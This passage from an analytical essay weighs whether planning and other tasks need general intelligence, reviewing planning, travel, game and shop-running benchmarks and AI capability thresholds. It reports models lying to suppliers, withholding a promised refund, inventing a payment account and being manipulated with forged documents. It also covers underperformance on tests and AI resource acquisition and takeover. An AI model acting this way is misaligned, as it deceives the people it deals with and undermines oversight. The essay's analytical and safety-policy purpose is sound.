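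Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested language models on normal and disguised versions of 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the normal problems, and none solved even 5% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the normal problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem, taking about a quarter of a second for each on a personal computer. o1-preview took at least 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents per problem.

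*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a preliminary human score of 70% for finding the optimal plan, so a system could fail about 30% of these problems and still match people.

o1-preview did much worse on larger problems, solving only 24% of those that needed at least 20 steps. It also had trouble recognising impossible goals. Given 100 of them, it correctly called 27 impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A depot manager with a planner like that would promise deliveries that nobody could make.

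As late as mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward and found that none planned robustly. Newer models have changed this. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The classical planners had 30 minutes for each problem, and the language models had to answer without tools. The table shows how many problems each system solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings in their place.

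| System | Type | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

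Familiarity with a problem still helps, but it no longer explains most of the success. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of disguised problem, including Blocksworld. It never recognised the other four, yet disguising them hardly lowered its scores.

The language models did best on problems that one simple idea can solve. In Spanner, for example, a worker walks one way along a corridor and needs enough single-use spanners to tighten the nuts at the end. A person soon sees that the worker should pick up every spanner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 of these problems, while LAMA, which searches without that idea, solved 15. But LAMA did better at planning the work of a team of planetary rovers, solving 34 problems to Gemini's 16.

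The three classical planners are also strong on different kinds of problem. Adding up the best planner's score on each kind gives 253, so running all three on every problem would solve at least that many, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Each planner needs one processor core and often only seconds, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

These planners are fairly general, since they accept any problem written in a standard planning language. A stricter test of the necessity claim would use a program written for one kind of problem. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) did not set out to show how much difference this could make, but their results in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* do so. The team, from Google DeepMind, tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro on problems where the blocks for the goal tower are buried in separate towers.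 LAMA failed or wrote wasteful plans beyond about 25 goal blocks, but Gemini found the shortest plan for some problems with over 100.

The planners had only 60 seconds per problem. More importantly, the length of the shortest plan follows from a formula:

cost = Σ 2 × depth(*b*) + 2(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of goal block *b*. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. If three goal blocks lie under four, three and two others, the hand must clear nine blocks and then stack two, which takes 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 22 actions. A program of a few lines could follow this method for any number of blocks. Gemini's success shows that it had found a good method and could follow it for a long time, but the task didn't need a general system.

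When two goal blocks shared a tower, the simple method no longer gave the shortest plan, and Gemini's valid plans were about 25% to 35% too long. The reported results for the simpler problems are not quite consistent. Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini's successful plans as always optimal, but report elsewhere that it solved about 58% of the problems and only 21% optimally.

### Trips with stated requirements

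Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed *TravelPlanner* as a test closer to the planning people do. A typical request might be for a five-day trip to two cities for two people, within a budget, with no flights and with rooms that allow pets. The system searches nearly four million records, most of them flights, and returns a plan for transport, meals, sights and lodging.

A program then checks the plan against up to 13 kinds of rule. Five cover the traveller's stated wishes, and the other eight are meant to be common sense, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice or booking one night where the minimum stay is two. A plan that breaks any rule fails. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for each of the 1,225 requests, spending about 12 minutes on each, so every request can be met.

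In early 2024, GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 0.6% of the requests, and the other four models that Xie and colleagues tested produced none. Later that year, o1-preview produced valid plans for 10%, even though it was given all the necessary information.

The best scores are now above 90%, more because systems divide the task into parts than because models have become stronger. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, report 94.4% on the benchmark's 180 validation requests when the system gets the information in advance, and 91.7% when it must search for it. Their software splits each request into transport, meals, sights and lodging. A language model proposes options for each part under its own rules, and a shared check sends the parts back if together they exceed the budget. *TriFlow* (2025), which similarly divides the work into stages, reached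 91.1% with GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

Yuan and colleagues used models that were already old or small, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. Under the same settings, asking for a plan directly worked for one request in 180. This is close to the comparison needed to test the necessity claim, because the structure around the model accounts for nearly all the improvement. People designed that structure for trips like these, which means much of the planning ability was in software they had written.

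### Writing the problem for a solver

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads the request and writes code that states it as a formal problem. A solver then does all of the searching.

Suppose the request is for two cities in five days, which means three journeys. Number the days from 0 to 4, and let *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ be the days of the journeys. The model writes *d*₁ = 0, *d*₃ = 4 and *d*₁ < *d*₂ < *d*₃, then adds conditions for the flights, rooms and budget. Given enough time, the solver either finds values that satisfy all the conditions or proves that none exist. If none exist, the solver identifies a set of conditions that conflict, and the model suggests that the traveller change the request, for example by choosing another destination.

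This method produced valid plans for 93.9% of the 1,000 test requests. Hao and colleagues report 93.3% on the smaller validation set, but Yuan and colleagues got only 85% on that set when they ran the method themselves, so its success depends somewhat on the details of the set-up.

The solver's guarantee covers only the problem as written. If the model leaves out the requirement that the traveller won't fly, the solver's plan can include flights and still meet every requirement it was given. Hao and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the model three worked examples that covered the kinds of requirement in the benchmark, so people had already decided most of which requirements could matter. They also tried the method on four new kinds of task, including the travelling salesman problem and a warehouse problem, without writing new examples. On average, it found the best solution 89% of the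 time. This is better evidence that the model can formulate problems itself, although these tasks were still puzzles with a definite best answer.

Software can catch some formulation errors. In the experiments of *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), models translate descriptions from 13 planning domains into a formal language. One program checks that the result is well formed, the planner Fast Downward tries to solve it, and the model has up to five rounds to fix errors. This feedback can reveal a misspelt condition or a goal that no plan can reach, but not that the model left out the low bridge on the depot's diversion, because the problem still passes both checks without the bridge. The experiments therefore also compare the plans with reference plans, which a depot wouldn't have when it needed to plan a diversion.

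Getting a formally stated problem to a suitable solver is becoming routine. In *Problem Reductions at Scale*, Pan, An and Liu (2026) used coding agents (language models that write and test software) to build a library of working reductions between hard problems. In about three months, the library grew to 190 problem types and 265 reductions. The largest earlier library they found covered fewer than 20 types.

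The library can also chain reductions. If one turns *n* parcels into 3*n* variables and the next turns *m* variables into *m*² conditions, together they turn *n* parcels into 9*n*² conditions. The library tracks this growth to choose a route that keeps the resulting problem small. A solver added for one problem can then solve every problem that the library can reduce to that one.

The agents wrote the code and reviewed one another's work, and the library tests reductions by solving small examples and checking the answers. Pan and colleagues had people choose which reductions to add, verify the algorithms, devise the standard examples and approve changes. They left verification to people partly because they thought language models reasoned poorly about difficult mathematics, though that may soon change. The choice of what to add depends on what users need, and Pan and colleagues see people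 as the source of that information.

All 190 types are closed problems. The library can turn a crew-scheduling problem into one that a standard solver accepts, but someone must first find out which crew members are available and which rules apply to them. This step matters most to the necessity claim. In the spectrum auction and on the electricity grid, people did this step and specialised software did the rest. If language models can do it reliably, one system can do the whole job, and only the formulation might need general intelligence.

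Even then, formulating the problem might not require general intelligence. One test would be to train a small model only to turn depot reports into formal problems, then compare it with a general model on reports that mention something new, such as a burst water main. If the small model did as well, the claim that general intelligence is necessary would fail for the formulation too. If it did well only on familiar disruptions, the claim would look stronger.

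### Requirements nobody states

Several newer travel tests require the system to work out more for itself. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on 533 solvable and 267 impossible requests, using invented but consistent data. Many requests mention a type of traveller, such as elderly people or a family with children, and the system has to infer which facilities those travellers need. GPT-5.6 did best, producing a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests. The median agent did so for 6.6%.

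GPT-5.6 met the unstated needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had any, but met every other kind of requirement at least 86.7% of the time. This gap may not show that the open part of the task is the hard part, because TREK scores the unstated needs with a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveller. A simple program that had the lists could do this part perfectly. Qi and colleagues' reference plans prove that a trip can satisfy the lists, but not that a thoughtful person would guess what is on them.

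*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hid requirements in the data. An agent might discover that a museum closes on the planned day, or that a more expensive item lowers a shopping basket's total price because it qualifies for a coupon. The best model, GPT-5.2, planned 35.0% of trips and 54.2% of baskets without an error.

Such scores partly reflect how strict the tests are. A planner that met each of 21 independent requirements 95% of the time would meet all of them in only 34% of trips (0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34). A single error may be serious for the traveller, such as a missed train, or minor, such as a slightly wrong total on the bill.

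Results on the travel tests also differ from those on formal planning tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' formal problems than GPT-5, 233 against 205. But it got only 0.7% of DeepPlanning's trips completely right, while GPT-5 got 18.9%. *TravelEval* (2026) found GPT-5 only marginally better than GPT-4o at planning trips, though GPT-5 solved ten times as many formal problems as GPT-4.1, a slightly newer model than GPT-4o. In *LiveGeo* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was 97.1% consistent in judging whether a journey was feasible, but passed most checks on the route itself only about a fifth of the time.

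Skill at formal planning therefore doesn't seem to be enough even to plan a holiday, let alone to do everything else people can. The low scores may also reflect trouble with the search tools or the required format, which a better set-up could fix. In *Trip+* (2026), where travellers change their minds during the conversation, models also often lost track of earlier wishes or made a plan when they should have asked a question.

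Models also sometimes fail to use abilities they have. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues tested separately how well each model could estimate a block's height, and calculated how tall a tower it would build if it used that skill fully. Their score is

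(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

A model scores 2/3 if it builds a 17 cm tower when random choices would average 15 cm and full use of its skill would give 18 cm. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements, though they measured well when that was the whole task. Someone who saw only the finished tower might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't measure or plan.

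### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests systems on small computer games without telling them the rules or the goal. A player has to work out both by trying actions and seeing what changes. People can solve all the games. A system scores well only if it solves them without using many more actions than people need.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These figures come from the foundation's tests. The foundation measured the 62.7% score with its standard *harness*, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the record of earlier play.

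Because the model was the same in both cases, the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% suggests that most of the remaining failures under the standard harness came from handling a long history, not from an inability to discover the goals. The higher figure can't fairly be compared with results from models that didn't have those features.

A small specialised neural network won a 2025 preview contest that used different games. It learned which actions changed the screen and scored about 13%, while the language models of the time scored close to zero. This limited evidence suggests that part of the task depends more on systematic exploration than on broad knowledge.

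The games are also less open-ended than some real planning tasks, because their designers defined every rule and objective and then hid them from the player. A system that discovers a hidden objective is doing something a solver can't, but it is finding an objective that someone has already defined. A depot owner who wants deliveries to "go smoothly", by contrast, may not have decided what that means.

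### Longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task models can complete. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about that long. Its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. The curve *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*) passes through both points, where *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the time a person needs. With *h* at 60 minutes, the curve gives 60/75 = 80% for a 15-minute task and 60/540 ≈ 11% for an eight-hour one.

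METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimates a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

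A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of separate tasks, most of which come with clear instructions and a way to score the result. It doesn't mean that a model can manage a depot for 16 hours. Running a business involves many small decisions whose effects accumulate. If a system had a 99% chance of getting through each day without a serious mistake, it would have a 2.6% chance of getting through a year without one (0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.026). People make serious mistakes too, so a system's success depends largely on whether it notices its mistakes and recovers from them.

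### Running a shop

Backlund and Petersson (2025), of the company Andon Labs, built a simulation called *Vending-Bench* to test this. A language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from factors such as price, weather and the day of the week.

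Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, while a person who tried the simulation once ended with $844. But Claude's worst run made no sales and ended with $476, less than it started with. In one failed run, the model tried to stock the vending machine before its order had arrived. It then declared the business closed, and when the $2 fees continued, it tried to report them to the FBI as a cybercrime. Such breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so Backlund and Petersson doubted that a lack of memory caused them.

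Later models earned more. Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in late 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Both results were far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could make. Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, also lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. A higher balance can therefore come from dishonesty as well as better planning.

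Anthropic tried the same idea with real goods and customers. *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. Claudius chose products, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

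Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reports that in most weeks the business no longer lost money, and that it had opened in New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer Claude models and given them better tools, including a stock list that showed what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and thought these checks helped a great deal. It was less impressed by a second AI agent it had appointed as chief executive, which approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

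Around the same time, *The Wall Street Journal* put a version of the shop in its newsroom, with much worse results. Journalists talked the AI running it into giving away most of its stock, including a games console. When a chief executive agent tried to restore order, the journalists used forged board meeting documents to remove its authority. The shop lost hundreds of dollars.

The simulation and the trials therefore gave different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on average than the one person who tried Vending-Bench, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money in an office. The customers probably explain much of the difference. The simulated customers follow a formula and can't ask for discounts, whereas Anthropic's employees asked constantly, and some were testing what Claudius would agree to. The newsroom's customers seem to have tried even harder.

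### Why the shops lost money

Poor planning explains only some of the losses. The table separates it from other failures and gives a simple safeguard where there is one.

| Kind of failure | What happened | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost | A minimum price based on cost |
| Memory and records | Claudius told customers to pay into an account that it had made up | A fixed payment link |
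| Judgement | A customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and Claudius didn't take the chance | No obvious rule |
| Resistance to manipulation | The newsroom's agents accepted forged board documents | Only the owner's account can change the rules |

None of these failures involved a difficult calculation. If a machine sells eight cans a day and deliveries take five days, the shopkeeper should reorder when stock falls to 40 cans plus a small reserve. Ordinary stock-control software has done such sums for decades. Most of the safeguards are just as simple, so a specialised program would have avoided many of the general model's mistakes. Such a program also can't interpret text, so flattery and forged documents would not have affected it.

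The same program could not have helped when an employee asked for a metal cube or a Scottish soft drink that the shop had never stocked. Whether the office shop needs general intelligence therefore depends on whether special orders are part of the job. For a machine that sells only crisps and cola, stock-control software with a fixed list of suppliers might well have earned more than Claudius. Such software would be a good competitor in Vending-Bench, where the model currently has to find the suppliers itself.

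Project Vend's later rounds can't show why the results improved, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures over the same period. Anthropic believes the procedures helped a great deal, but it bases this on watching the shops rather than on a controlled comparison. A controlled comparison could use four shops with similar customers, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new tools. If the old model did nearly as well as the new one when both had the new tools, better record-keeping would explain most of the improvement, rather than greater general ability.

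## What follows for capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a law or a developer's policy requires extra safeguards. If a task is AI-complete, it may seem to mark such a threshold. The argument has three steps:

1. The task is AI-complete, so any system that can do it could be used to do everything else people can do.
2. Some of the things people can do are dangerous, so a system that can do all of them needs the safeguards meant for general systems.
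3. Anyone who automates the task should therefore have to apply those safeguards.

The first step is to check whether any system that can do the task must have general intelligence. If not, the argument fails, however difficult the task is. Even a true sufficiency claim may hold only at a very high standard of performance. For example, scheduling a depot's vans is AI-complete if the planner must obey every note anyone could write, including notes that make the order of departure depend on the answer to a riddle. But a system can run a real depot for years while ignoring such notes. A regulator would therefore learn little from hearing that a depot is run automatically, and would learn more by sending the planner notes that make the order depend on the answers to chemistry questions, then checking the order in which the vans leave.

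The necessity claim supports a different rule, that nobody can automate the task while general systems are withheld. Suppose a government bans general systems but wants its depots automated. It can do both if a specialised system can run a depot, though the software may cost more. Otherwise, it has to give up one of those aims.

The necessity claim doesn't by itself justify the safeguards. A system that does what no specialised system can do must be general, but only general enough for the task. A system that reads notes, bargains with drivers and shows common sense may know nothing about viruses. Its breadth is a good reason to test it for dangerous abilities, but doesn't show that it has them.

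The record is also a reason for caution about claims that a task needs general intelligence. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI systems have met several of the field's "grand challenges" with far less generality than people expected. A government that believed the earlier predictions would have overestimated what it would lose by withholding general systems.

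### Breadth and computing power

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold partly by breadth. The definition quoted in *Article 51* covers models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's guidelines don't define "significant generality" (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), so the Commission uses a rule of thumb based on whether training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and whether the model can generate language, images or video (European Commission, *General FAQ*). A working paper earlier in 2025 had proposed 10²² FLOP (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

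The Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, whose developers must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can contest that. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of parameters and the size of the training data, which are listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*.

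Computing power is easy to measure before a model is tested, but it is an indirect measure of danger. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 10²⁴ in two years, and the presumption would no longer cover it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that less advanced models may also pose systemic risks, through their reach or through *scaffolding*, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much scaffolding can affect performance. The presumption can also cover a model that turns out to have no dangerous ability.

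### Named dangers

OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds mainly by how well a model can do particular dangerous tasks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. For example, a model reaches the "High" level for weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has thresholds for weapons and for AI research.

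These thresholds depend on neither the sufficiency claim nor the necessity claim. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, it doesn't matter whether it can also run a depot. But somebody has to think of the danger in advance and devise a good test for it. A model may also do worse on the test than it could, as when the models Everitt and colleagues studied took too few measurements of their blocks. A company's policy also covers only that company's models.

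### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a threshold that combines three properties: autonomy, or independence of action; generality, or breadth and adaptability; and intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks. He thinks people are so effective because they combine all three, and that machines that did the same could replace them altogether. Developers of systems high in all three would face *strict liability*, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. More limited systems would get lighter regulation and protection from that liability. He also wants hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI.

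A planner that proposes routes for a dispatcher to approve would get the lighter treatment, even if it planned far better than any person. This avoids much of the needless regulation that a threshold based only on computing power would cause. But autonomy depends partly on how the owner uses the system. If the dispatcher leaves and the owner lets the planner send out the vans itself, the system becomes more autonomous even though the model hasn't changed. A regulator that checked only the model before release would miss that change.

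### A molecule generator

A specialised system can be dangerous and still fall below a generality threshold. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described one in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their company used software that proposes new molecules and scores them, rewarding useful effects on the body and penalising toxicity. To prepare for a conference on weapons control, they made the software reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their target score, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted would be more toxic.

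The researchers didn't make any of the molecules. Turning the list into a weapon would take ingredients, a laboratory and considerable skill, and some of the predictions would be wrong. Still, software that couldn't hold a conversation or plan a delivery round did one dangerous part of the work.

The EU's thresholds for general-purpose models would not apply to such a system. It does one kind of task, like the weather models that Technology's Legal Edge lists as likely to fall outside the rules. It would probably also need little computing power. A network trained for a day on a chip that does 10¹⁴ operations a second uses about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is over 10,000 times below the Commission's 10²³ threshold and about a million times below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission also could not designate it as a systemic risk, because both routes to designation in *Article 51*, as reproduced by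 RGPD, are open only to general-purpose models. Other laws, such as those on chemical weapons, would still apply to anyone who used the results.

The table compares this system with two imaginary ones.

| System | EU systemic-risk rules | Test for a named danger | Aguirre's combined threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule generator set to seek toxicity | Not covered | Covered, if someone has to test it | Below it, because a person operates a narrow tool |
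| Language model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP but no dangerous ability | Presumed to be covered | Not covered | Below it, unless the model is also highly capable and autonomous |
| General model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that breaks into computers unsupervised | Covered only if evaluated or designated as high-impact | Covered | Above it, if all three properties are high enough |

A generality threshold is still useful for dangers that nobody has thought to name, since a broad system is more likely to have unexpected abilities. It should complement tests for named dangers, which should also cover specialised systems.

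### Many services instead of one agent

All these thresholds are harder to apply if general ability is spread over many systems. Drexler argues that it could be, through *comprehensive AI services*, a collection of systems that each do a limited task and together can do anything people can, including building new services. No single agent has to be able to do everything. If a depot owner starts to carry refrigerated medicines, for example, one service works out what she needs, another builds a planner for it, and others test the planner and monitor it in use.

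Drexler accepts that such a collection would have general intelligence, but denies that it has to be in one agent with goals of its own. He claims that such agents "offer no compelling value" beyond what services can provide. Separate services also have safety advantages, because people can test each one and have competing services check one another's work. But he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and concedes that bad actors could use the services, that services could interact in ways that resemble a goal-seeking agent, and that someone could use them to build a dangerous agent.

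If a regulator examined each service separately, every one might fall below a generality threshold while the collection was far above it. The sensible remedy is to assess what the services can do when connected to each other and to whatever decides which one to use.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) doubts that services would remain limited. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how separate services would share such an impression. Different tasks also use many of the same mental abilities, so it may be more efficient to build one system that has them all. Something also has to combine the services for each new task. That coordinator would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow a plan for a long time, which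 would make it much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

Ngo also expects firms to remove people from the process. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice, or on how another system carries it out, no longer contributes anything. The firm may then merge its systems into one and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

Results on travel planning give some support to each side. Dividing a trip into transport, meals and lodging raised scores greatly, but people had worked out the division beforehand. Drexler's proposal needs software that can find such divisions for new tasks, and Ngo's objection is strongest for tasks that nobody knows how to divide.

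Language models have changed the economics of choosing between general and task-specific systems. Barnett, in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, gives an example in which automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but 100 tasks cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion.

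In Barnett's example, which is a practical counterpart to the sufficiency claim, whoever has paid to automate one task in this way can automate almost any other for a thousandth of the price. This follows from the method rather than the task, so automating translation would be as good a sign of that ability as automating a depot. The threshold should therefore apply to the general model, which is broadly where the EU puts it. Barnett expects developers to shrink the adapted versions to make them cheaper to run, so the program that does the translating may be quite narrow. He also notes that a fault in the general model could spread to every version, but that only a few firms can afford to build such models, which makes regulation easier.

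In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a later review of his own proposal, Drexler grants that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one language model can translate, summarise and write code. He also thinks that general agents may be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people will probably build them even though services make them less valuable. However, he notes that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs, and he still knows of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent is worth more than a well-organised group of limited ones.

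### AI research as the deciding task

AI research is a better task than running a depot for setting the threshold. A system that can do AI research needn't have any other ability, because it can build other systems that do. This is like a reduction from other tasks to AI research. But each conversion may take months, a lot of computing power and data that nobody has yet collected, unlike pasting a question into a customer's note.

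Anthropic's policy measures this ability by whether AI has doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period, so that two years' progress at the average rate of 2018 to 2024 takes one year. The 2025 version of the policy estimated that rate as a 35-fold increase each year in *effective compute*, which counts better methods as well as more computing power. Two such years in one would be an increase of 35², or about 1,200-fold. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a higher bar for speed. AI reaches its "Critical" level for self-improvement if it produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or if a research agent outperforms human scientists.

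In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and without supervision, people would still need 74% of the original time to do the rest, so the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work. The calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with the rest, which would raise the figure, and any delay while researchers wait for computing power, which would lower it. By early October, Anthropic had not announced that a model met its test.

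The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

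The qualifier "well-defined" matters because research, like running a depot, has both closed and open parts. Making a given model train faster without losing accuracy is close to a closed task, and agents have beaten expert results on several tasks of this kind. Deciding which question is worth asking, or what evidence would settle it, is an open task.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the open-ended part of research with what they call *shadow evaluations*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a table of data has changed in ways that could mislead a model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional money for experiments. The papers' original authors then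 reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. had asked for predictions expected the engineering to fail. But the agents showed poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that the papers weren't good enough, and pointed out many of the faults that Kirgis et al. later identified. The agents added caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

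Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, although that agent ran out of money after two days. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the submissions, and had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their group were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check them. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

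The study and the companies' September announcements are compatible. Agents may do a growing share of the well-defined work while remaining poor at choosing what to do next. The disagreement is over how much that weakness matters. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score. If most of it depends on improving a known score, agents could double the pace of progress without being able to write a good paper. The necessity claim would then be false for the kind of AI research that matters most, and a threshold set at general intelligence would come too late.

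Measuring the pace of progress avoids that problem but gives little warning. If a company takes six months to confirm that its pace has doubled, it will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in a year. Shadow evaluations could show earlier whether agents are learning to do the open part, but each one requires an unpublished paper and days of its authors' time.

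## What follows for the control of resources

Governments and developers want extra safeguards for general systems partly because they fear such a system could take control of money, computers or factories and prevent people from taking them back. If specialised software can also gain or hold resources in harmful ways, safeguards aimed only at general systems do not cover that risk.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

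The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire resources, since they usually make the goal easier to achieve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources, staying in operation and becoming more capable. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the extreme example of a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. Even that system would have a reason to take over as many physical resources as it could, because it could calculate more digits with more computers.

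In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists six abilities that could help a machine gain control: planning towards distant goals, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology, earning money, and improving AI systems. A machine with all six would be very general. But acquiring a resource may take only one of them, and a specialised solver can do it in a simple enough setting.

The textile works that illustrated Kantorovich's method is such a setting. The solver found that an extra square metre of cloth was worth half a point, but it had no option to buy any. Suppose the planners let it buy cloth at 0.3 points per square metre. It buys 200 square metres for 60 points, stops making towels and makes 300 sheets, which raises its score from 800 to 840. The solver has acquired resources because they served its goal, though it is still a specialised program.

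The optimiser stops at 200 square metres of cloth because there is no sewing time left to use more. It will also never borrow cloth, steal it or lobby the ministry for it, because nobody listed those actions. General intelligence matters most for the open task of finding unlisted ways to get resources.

### A theorem about keeping options open

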